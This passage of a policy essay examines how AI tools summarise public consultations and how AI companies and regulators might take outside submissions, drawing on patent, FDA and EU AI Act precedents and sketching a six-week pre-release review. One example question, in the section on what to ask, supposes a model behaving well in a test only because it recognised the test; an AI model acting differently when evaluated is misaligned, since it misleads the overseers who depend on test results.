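Consult is weakest at handling points that nobody expected. In the Scottish test, reviewers could label an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that wasn't on the list of themes. They used the label 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", Consult had labelled the answer "No Reason Given", and the reviewers removed that label. Some uses of "Other" were reviewers' mistakes, and most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult drafted and then condensed.

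Makinson and colleagues stress that such errors hardly changed the ranking of themes, which matters most if officials want to know what the public cares about. That finding is much less reassuring if officials are looking for mistakes in a draft. The objection that halted the EPA's plan in *Ohio* may have come from a single comment. A tool could miss such a comment and still rank the themes correctly.

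Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. Those 22 hours come to less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have checked each one properly. The team also read stakeholders' submissions in detail themselves, so a water company's submission was more likely to be read by a person than a customer's was.

In May 2025 the UK government planned to use Consult soon on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. But by September 2026 the tool was still being tested on a few live consultations and was closed to new ones, with a wider launch planned for 2027, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

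### Whose views did Canada's summaries cover?

Canada went further and let AI help write the summary. In October 2025 its innovation ministry, ISED, asked the public 26 questions about a national AI strategy, and more than 11,300 people gave over 64,600 answers. ISED's *Summary of Inputs* (2026) says the ministry used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find common themes. Human reviewers checked the analysis, but some of the published text came directly from the models, as BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* points out. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) noted that the ministry had published all 32 papers from its expert advisers but not the public's answers, so readers could check only the summary of the experts' papers against the originals.

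Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* has since compared two of the public summaries with the answers they were based on. The data contain 5,253 records from 2,861 participants, most of whom answered on both topics: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust.

The method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Mahajan converted every answer and every sentence of the official summaries this way, then measured each answer's coverage, meaning how close it was to the summary. Average coverage shows how well the summary reflects the answers as a whole, and comparing coverage between groups of similar answers shows whose views it reflects least.

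In the current version of the paper, the official summaries covered the answers somewhat better on average than random text of the same length. Whether that advantage was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. Poor coverage was concentrated among people who criticised educational technology or who distrusted technology and its oversight. Mahajan also built alternative summaries of the same length from participants' own sentences. These covered both the average answer and the worst-covered answers better than the official summaries did, even when tested on answers not used to build them. The gaps were therefore not just a result of keeping the summaries short.

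Mahajan's first version, from April 2026, had much harsher main findings. It reported that both summaries did 8–9% worse than a baseline of randomly chosen participants, and that they "effectively excluded" about one participant in six. The later version uses a different baseline and reverses the comparison, so the paper no longer supports the claim that the summaries were worse than random. The one-in-six figure also depended heavily on the cut-off for exclusion. Moving it from half a standard deviation to two lowered the excluded share on education from 31.8% to 1.6%. If the main cut-off was one standard deviation below the average, as these figures suggest, about a sixth of participants would have fallen below it under almost any summary.

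The finding about critics remains in the revised version. In the first version, 88% of the 193 answers in the group most distrustful of technology and oversight fell below the cut-off, compared with none of the 503 in a group about building public trust in AI. Two other embedding models ranked individual answers differently but put the same groups at a disadvantage.

Low coverage doesn't always mean that a summary left a view out. One of the six sentences in the official summary on trust mentions strong scepticism and a demand for strict regulation, so a minister who read it would know that many people were hostile. Short answers also scored lower, and a blunt two-line answer may differ greatly in style from official prose even when the summary reports its point. The evidence of an omission is stronger for education, where the first version found that the summary presented the argument for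 workforce skills but left out the criticism of classroom technology. Neither finding shows that AI did worse than civil servants would have, since Mahajan had no human-written summary for comparison.

### Do the benefits outweigh the harms?

AI makes submissions easier to write, which helps people whom the old system kept out. A nurse who works nights, or a shopkeeper who writes poorly in English, may know exactly how a rule will fail but lack the time or writing skill to explain it. Learning for Sustainability's *AI can produce the record of participation without the participation* points out that the effort of taking part was never evenly shared, which weakens the case for preserving it. Using AI to read submissions helps the same people, because an office with four staff and 50,000 letters could not read them all closely.

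Using AI to write submissions and using AI to read them could each encourage the other. Mahajan's first version found that longer answers in a confident, directive style were covered better in summaries. If someone had a chatbot expand two angry sentences into a page of policy language, the summary would probably cover their view better, even though the page contained nothing new. If people learn this, officials will get longer submissions and need AI more to read them.

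AI probably improves a consultation meant to gather arguments and facts, provided someone checks for those that appear in only a few submissions. But it damages a consultation that uses the number of letters to measure opinion.

### Identity checks, duplicates and audits

The Southern California agency is considering a secure portal for comments. Requiring people to confirm their address before their comment counted would have prevented much of the trouble there, and would work far better than writing to 172 people afterwards. It wouldn't stop a firm that controls thousands of addresses, and stricter checks would put off people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting on an employer. An agency could reasonably leave unconfirmed comments out of any count, since a claim to speak for 20,000 residents depends on whether they exist and agreed. It could still read those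 comments for their arguments, because whether a threshold is set wrong doesn't depend on who noticed it.

Screening out AI-written text is a worse idea. It would penalise a shopkeeper who used AI for help with English, while a campaign firm could have people lightly edit its letters to get them past the screen.

Merging duplicates deals with volume more directly. Software can group letters by meaning, reducing 20,000 letters to, say, three arguments, with a count of how many people sent each. But if a resident adds one original fact to a campaign's letter, the software may file it with the rest. Because Consult rarely identified unfamiliar points, officials should separately review whatever each letter adds to the template.

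Audits of summaries needn't take long. In the Scottish test, Consult used the label "No Reason Given" 1,086 times. At 23 seconds each, a person could have checked them all in about seven hours and found roughly 250 where reviewers thought Consult should have recorded a reason. Auditors can also use embedding models to find the answers furthest from a draft summary, but people then have to read those answers and judge whether the summary missed them, because the scores vary with the model. Outsiders can run these checks only if the government publishes the responses.

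Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024), in *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, interviewed seven politicians and 13 civil servants in Chile and Uruguay about using software to analyse citizens' comments. The politicians wanted tools that would show the public a fair and modern process, while the civil servants wanted to process the comments faster. Neither group could clearly identify who should deal with the harm if a government adopted such a tool carelessly.

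## How should an AI company or regulator take submissions so that they count?

The US Patent and Trademark Office regularly takes technical evidence from outsiders and strictly limits what they may send. Researchers have also measured how often its staff used that evidence, which hardly anyone has done for an AI consultation.

### What the patent office asks for

A patent examiner has roughly 15 to 20 hours to decide whether an invention is new, and spends much of that time searching for earlier patents, articles and other publications that describe the idea. Since September 2012, anyone not involved in an application has been able to send the examiner published documents, with a short explanation of why each one matters.

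*Preissuance Submissions By Third Parties* (Haines, Celsa and Brandenburg, 2024) gives an example of an acceptable explanation. Somebody wants to patent a mixture of chemicals A, B, C and D. The sender points out that claim 4 of an earlier patent publication describes a mixture of A, B, C and E, and that page 4 of another publication explains why D is equivalent to E. If the sender adds that the new mixture is therefore unpatentable, the patent office discards the submission, because only the examiner may draw that conclusion. It also discards explanations that consist only of "See Document 1".

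Before 2012, outsiders could send the US patent office (USPTO) documents about a patent application but couldn't explain them. According to USPTO's *Report on Implementation of the AIA* (2015), this made the documents less valuable and discouraged people from sending them. The office now charges $180 for every ten documents, or $72 for small organisations, but a sender's first submission on an application is free if it contains three documents or fewer. The office reasoned that a few well-chosen documents are more likely to help the examiner, which offsets the cost of processing them. After public feedback, it also raised the limit for explanations in its online form from 250 characters to 1,000, according to an archived version of USPTO's *Third-Party Preissuance Submissions*.

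Patent examiners used the submitted material in their written decisions on only 35 of 253 applications (13.8%) that had received both a submission and a decision. The figures come from *An Assessment of the Impact of Pre-Issuance Submissions on the Patent Examination* (Kapelner, Palmer and Sheldon, 2013), a student project that the patent office sponsored.

That figure understates the benefit, since a document can show an examiner where to search without appearing in the decision. In a survey of 93 examiners, 52% found the submission moderately or greatly useful, and 13% found it useless. Examiners spent an average of 1.17 hours on each one, about 6–8% of the time they have for an application. The explanations were supposed to be concise, but one was 37 pages long. Nearly half of the examiners thought the explanations had saved them time, while about a quarter thought they had taken extra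 time.

Among examiners who found the explanation greatly helpful, 83% rated the submission moderately or greatly useful, compared with 38% of the other examiners. The explanation may not account for the whole difference, because someone who knows the subject well enough to find the right document can probably also explain it.

More submissions from outsiders can mean more work for the people who review them. In the earlier Peer-to-Patent pilot, which began in 2007, volunteers discussed patent applications online, rated one another's prior art submissions and sent the examiner the ten best. In *The Unintended Consequences of Crowd-sourced Patent Examination*, Mitra-Kahn and Kim compared 225 applications in the pilot with 580 similar ones outside it. Examiners approved slightly fewer of the pilot applications, but they put twice as much effort into searching after their first decision. Applicants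 also asked more often to continue after a final rejection. Mitra-Kahn and Kim saw no net benefit from the pilot.

Applicants had volunteered for the pilot, partly to get an earlier decision, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Mitra-Kahn and Kim tried to correct for this by using the delay between an application's filing and its publication to predict who would join. This works only if the delay has no other connection with the outcome. But missing paperwork often causes such delays, and weak applications may be more likely to have missing paperwork, so the estimates are less reliable than they look.

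Lampe (2023), in *Crowdsourcing in patent examination*, also studied the pilot and found no effect on the chance of getting a patent, but examiners relied more on unusual and less formal sources, such as non-patent material. This is some evidence that outsiders can widen what an official considers even when the decision stays the same.

An AI company could copy the relevance statement almost unchanged. Submitters would have to identify a passage in the company's draft, explain what is wrong with it, cite the evidence and propose a change. But copying the ban on conclusions would be a mistake. Examiners apply a legal test of novelty that outsiders don't set, whereas many people want to argue with an AI company about how much risk is acceptable.

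### When to ask, and what to ask

For *Democratizing Rule Development*, Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski interviewed dozens of US officials and found that many agencies consult people before publishing a draft, while the agencies are still open to other approaches, but not very systematically. Most of these opportunities depend on people volunteering, so they still miss those who usually don't take part: small firms, local and tribal governments, independent experts, and people with first-hand knowledge of the problem. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski want agencies to work out, for each rule, who is missing and what those people know, and then seek them out.

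People who are asked early have nothing specific to criticise, which helps explain why so many responses to the AI Action Plan request were general. Two short rounds would work better than one long one. An AI company could hold the first when it chooses its safety tests, months before a release, because engineers can't redesign a test in the final week. The second would take comments on the draft risk report.

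Comments that arrive after a decision are worth less. US agencies sometimes issue an urgent rule first and take comments afterwards. Levin describes courts that distrusted this practice because officials become attached to a rule once it is in force. He broadly sides with a federal advisory body that would let such a rule stand if the agency has reviewed and answered the late comments. A company that has to release a security fix overnight could reasonably release it first and then review and answer comments, but it would have no such excuse for a product launch it had planned for months.

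Specific questions get more useful answers than a general invitation. Asking "Do you have any views on our approach to deception?" encourages people to write an essay, while asking "How could we tell whether the model behaved well in test 7 only because it recognised a test?" encourages them to suggest a method that engineers can try. But whoever writes the questions also decides what people will discuss, as OpenAI's staff did when they chose the prompts for their public survey. The last question should therefore be what the draft has left out, and a person should read all the answers to it, because sorting software is weakest at handling them.

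### Which submissions need a reply?

US courts have required agencies to answer significant comments but have had trouble defining "significant". Levin reports that under a common test, a comment is significant if it is relevant and accepting its point would require the agency to change the rule. He suggests asking whether the agency could reasonably have failed to take account of the comment.

Two federal appeals courts disagreed about how fully the US Treasury had to answer a letter from the New York Land Conservancy. The conservancy had warned that part of a tax rule might discourage people from donating rights over their land for conservation. One court held that the Treasury had replied too briefly. The other held that it hadn't needed to reply, because the letter expressed general concern and left officials to guess how this related to the provision in dispute. If the Treasury had required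 a relevance statement, the conservancy would have had to name the provision and explain the connection, which would have prevented much of this disagreement.

The main drawback of a duty to respond is the staff time it takes, which can slow decisions badly. A company can limit this work by answering each distinct point once, however many people raised it. In each answer, the company should say whether it accepts the point, explain why and show any change in the text. Merely noting an objection isn't enough, and courts have struck down rules when regulators did only that.

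An alternative is a fixed checklist, like the one in a bill the House of Representatives passed in 2011, which would have made agencies discuss the same considerations in every rulemaking. Levin objects that agencies would have spent time on issues nobody cared about, whereas commenters can be relied on to raise what matters. His argument is convincing for rules that affect well-organised industries but weaker for AI, where few people understand the most serious risks and some of those people work for the company. If nobody writes in about a danger, that may only be because no outsider knows enough to notice it. A short checklist of severe risks, plus a duty to answer comments, would cover both the issues commenters raise and the severe risks they might miss.

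### Who pays, and who is missing?

The patent office requires the person who files a submission to sign it, but lets that person act for a funder who stays anonymous. This does little harm, because the examiner can check the document. An AI company would have to take some claims on trust, such as "our members have seen this safeguard fail". It should therefore require filers to name anyone who wrote or paid for the submission, and any affected company that supplies a large part of their income. Naming those companies would close the gap that court rules on amicus briefs leave for general funding. These requirements would discourage some employees and small groups from filing, so a trusted third party should be able to confirm who they are without telling the company.

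Disclosure doesn't help people who never file. When nobody in a case will defend one side, the Supreme Court can appoint a lawyer to do it. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the government agreed with its opponent that the structure of a consumer protection agency was unconstitutional, so the Court appointed Paul Clement, a former Solicitor General, to defend it. He lost on that question by five votes to four, but the justices had to deal with a serious argument they would otherwise have heard only from volunteers.

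An AI company could similarly appoint someone to make the best case against a release, or to speak for people with no organisation, like the future patients whom nobody represented in *Jaffee*. The company might choose a weak opponent, so a university or a group of past reviewers could make the choice instead. The company should pay the same fee whatever the opponent concludes.

California's Public Utilities Commission can make a utility cover the costs of a consumer group that contributed substantially to a decision and would otherwise have struggled to afford taking part. This rewards useful work, but the group has to find the money first and may never get it back. A small grant in advance would reach groups that can't take that risk. Twenty grants of $5,000 would come to $100,000, which is little for a company launching a major AI model. Some recipients would produce nothing of value.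 Others might soften their criticism in the hope of another grant, which is a good reason to let an outside body award the money.

### Facts that outsiders can't see

The patent office accepts only published material, not trade secrets or confidential company documents. That rule suits patents because the office is deciding whether an invention was already publicly known. It would work poorly for judging whether an AI company's safeguards are effective, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

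OpenAI proposed a federal system for AI safety in June 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that it would let a company write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact. An annual audit would check whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the report was complete. Khan thinks a regulator needs to hold a confidential, unredacted copy, and somebody needs the authority to rule on disputed redactions.

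A company could appoint such a person without waiting for a law. It could also ask reviewers who already have confidential access, such as embedded assessors, to check things for people who don't. Suppose a university researcher suspects that a model's good test scores depend on a few easy questions. She could ask a reviewer to check the hidden data and, without revealing any test questions, publish one of three answers: the data support her suspicion, they don't, or they can't settle it. The reviewer would have to refuse requests designed to extract secrets piece by piece, and would have time for only a few dozen requests in each round.

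### Who can delay a decision?

A company can answer every submission and still release the model the next day, so some outsiders want a way to pause a release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long experience of how companies can abuse this kind of pause.

Anyone may send the FDA a citizen petition asking it to take or refrain from an action. Makers of brand-name drugs have often used petitions to question the safety or quality of a cheaper generic shortly before its approval. If the FDA delayed approval until it had answered the petition, the brand-name company could keep its monopoly for months and pay only for a lawyer to write the petition.

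In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission sued Shire ViroPharma, accusing it of making 43 filings with the FDA and bringing three lawsuits to delay generic versions of Vancocin, an antibiotic for serious gut infections. The FDA had rejected the company's petition and approved the generics in 2012. The courts dismissed the commission's case because the conduct had ended years earlier, so they never decided whether the filings were illegal.

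Congress had already reformed the petition process in 2007. The FDA may no longer delay approving a generic drug because of a petition unless that is necessary to protect public health. Congress gave the agency 180 days to answer such petitions, then cut the limit to 150 in 2012. Petitioners must certify when they learned of the information they rely on and who is paying them. The FDA can immediately reject a petition if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue.

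The reform did not end weak petitions. *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied* (Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti, 2016) found that the FDA denied 92% of such petitions filed between 2011 and 2015. A denied petition isn't necessarily dishonest, and the FDA has reported that very few petitions have delayed an approval since the reform. But petitions still take up the time of scientists who could be reviewing drugs.

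AI companies would have the same temptation, since they could gain a great deal by delaying a competitor's model for a month. The FDA's rules on dates, payment and quick rejection would work well for AI. Its strong presumption against delay would fit less well, because a generic copies a drug that patients have taken for years, while a new AI model has no such record. Submitters should be able to get a short pause more easily than the FDA's rule allows, but they should need much better evidence for a long one.

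Under Article 90 of the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for extra duties on systemic risk. It must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from the company, a power that ordinary commenters don't have.

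An alert doesn't oblige the AI Office to investigate. Under the Act, once the Commission has received an alert and informed a board of representatives from the member states, it "may" use its powers to require documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, make the company restrict or withdraw it. It is unclear whether the panel has issued any alerts, and Article 90 doesn't require anyone to publish them. An alert would be much harder to ignore if the Commission had to state within, say, two weeks whether it will act, and why.

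US proposals differ on whether officials should be able to stop a release. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, as Khan explains, federal evaluators would have to test a model before its release but couldn't block the release, and the company could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. Anthropic's competing proposal, published eight days later and modelled on aircraft regulation, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

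*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), includes a useful limit on the power to halt dangerous activity. Named senior officials could order an immediate halt, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Outsiders couldn't issue the order, though their evidence could prompt one. Because the halt would expire by default, officials couldn't keep a model off the market by failing to decide, as the FDA could once do with a generic drug.

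### A worked example: release in six weeks

Suppose a company plans to release a model on day 42 and wants outsiders to examine its draft risk report first. It has already consulted experts on its choice of tests.

Anyone may file, including competitors, but each person or organisation gets one two-page submission. Organisations under common control count as one. The two pages must include the relevance statement and the funding disclosure. Filers can attach data, but staff only have to open the parts that the two pages cite. Three reviewers with confidential access, and the person appointed to argue against release, may each write ten pages.

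| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company publishes the draft, five questions, and the test results that would stop the release. It also gives a reviewer a sealed list of changes it already plans to make. |
| 1–14 | Submissions are open. |
| 15–21 | Staff read the submissions and group them by point. |
| 22–25 | The company publishes its list of points, and filers can object if it has missed or misread theirs. |
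| 26–32 | Engineers check factual claims and rerun tests where necessary. |
| 33 | The company publishes its replies and a revised report with the changes marked. |
| 34–37 | Filers and reviewers can ask for a delay, in one page, if the company has not dealt with a serious point. |
| 40 | A board member with no role in the product decides whether to delay the release, for up to 14 days. |
| 42 | The company releases the model unless the board member has delayed it. |

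A good reply would be short and specific. For example, the company might write: "Four people thought our hacking test gave the model too few attempts. We allowed ten attempts instead of one, and the score rose from 41% to 58%. We had said on day 0 that we would stop the release if the score reached 70%, so we went ahead, but we now monitor use of the model for hacking more closely."

The sealed list would help show which changes the submissions caused. If the closer monitoring was already on the list, the four filers can't take credit for it. If it wasn't, they probably can, though staff might have thought of it themselves in the following weeks. The company should keep the list, the submissions, each version of the report and the names of those who made each decision, and publish whatever it safely can three months later.

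Reading submissions takes the most staff time. If the company received 2,664 submissions, as many as the AI comments that Tran and colleagues analysed, spending 30 minutes on each would take 1,332 hours. If each person read for 35 hours, the company would need about 38 people to finish in the week available. Even 30 minutes may be too little for technical material. At the 1.17 hours that patent examiners took, the total would be about 3,100 hours.

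Most companies would get far fewer than 2,664 submissions, but a controversial release might attract that many. The two-page limit makes it possible to sort them. Six readers have a total of 210 hours in a week. If they spend three minutes on each submission to check the relevance statement and group similar points, they use 133 hours. The remaining 77 hours are enough to read about 150 submissions properly.

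They should spend 15 of those hours reading 30 submissions picked at random from the ones they had set aside. If three of the 30 contained a serious new point, the sorting might have missed around 250 such submissions in total. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate, but that result would be a clear reason to postpone the reply and read more.

### Why a company might refuse

The most obvious objection is delay. In the example, the consultation fits into the six weeks before a planned release, so the only extra delay is the 14 days that the board member can impose. Two weeks can still matter if a competitor is about to launch. A company that can't accept that delay should say so on day 0, so that outsiders can decide whether commenting is worth their time.

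Publishing a risk report can also be dangerous, because a detailed account of a biology test could help someone misuse the model, and an account of training methods could help competitors. The company can usually publish what it measured, the result and the threshold without revealing the questions or methods. Reviewers should read the rest on the company's own computers, since a copy kept elsewhere could also be stolen.

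Lawyers may worry more that a company's published reply dismissing an outsider's safety warning could become evidence in a lawsuit if someone is later hurt. Because of this risk, some lawyers will advise against asking the question. Legislators could reduce the risk by providing that a company's decision to fix a problem doesn't count as an admission that the earlier version was unsafe. US evidence rules already give similar protection to safety improvements made after an accident. No law should protect a company that ignored a specific, credible warning, because fear of being sued for that gives the company a good reason to read submissions carefully.

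Frequent filers will learn the system and could come to dominate it. Some of that is desirable, because experienced filers can be very useful, as the Solicitor General is to the Supreme Court. But a trade association with ten lawyers could become the only outsider that knows how to fill in the form. Limiting each organisation to one submission keeps the volume down, and grants help newcomers. The company could also publish each year how many points it accepted from businesses, universities, campaign groups and individuals. A large gap would be a reason to review the rejected submissions from groups with few accepted points, though it wouldn't prove capture, because one group may have sent better evidence.

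The hardest objection to answer is that a company could follow every step after it has made up its mind, writing courteous replies, fixing some wording and releasing the model as planned. No procedure can force people to keep an open mind, but publishing the stopping results on day 0 makes it harder to explain away a bad test later. The company should also say which questions it has already settled. If it has already decided to release some version of the model, submitters can concentrate on the safeguards.

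### What companies can do alone, and what needs a law

A company could adopt everything in the six-week example immediately, but it could also drop it as soon as a consultation went badly. Only a law can require every company to take part, give a regulator the confidential evidence, or let an official stop a release against the company's wishes.

Three federal proposals from late 2026, none of which is law, focus on those powers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, giving officials much of the access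 that METR now has only by invitation.

These powers would help officials more directly than they would help outsiders. A new regulator's binding rules would normally have to go through notice and comment, so outsiders could criticise a draft safety standard and expect a reply. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would give outsiders less to comment on. Khan criticises OpenAI's blueprint for leaving this process out, because public comment makes it harder for the companies to shape the rules in private and gives them some warning of coming rules. ARI would let developers contribute to standards but not write them.

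US law generally treats approving a particular model as granting a licence, and notice and comment doesn't apply to licences. Unless Congress added a right to comment, an outsider could help write the general standard and still have no say when the regulator applied it to a specific model. Companies could invite comments themselves by publishing their draft risk reports before they apply for approval.
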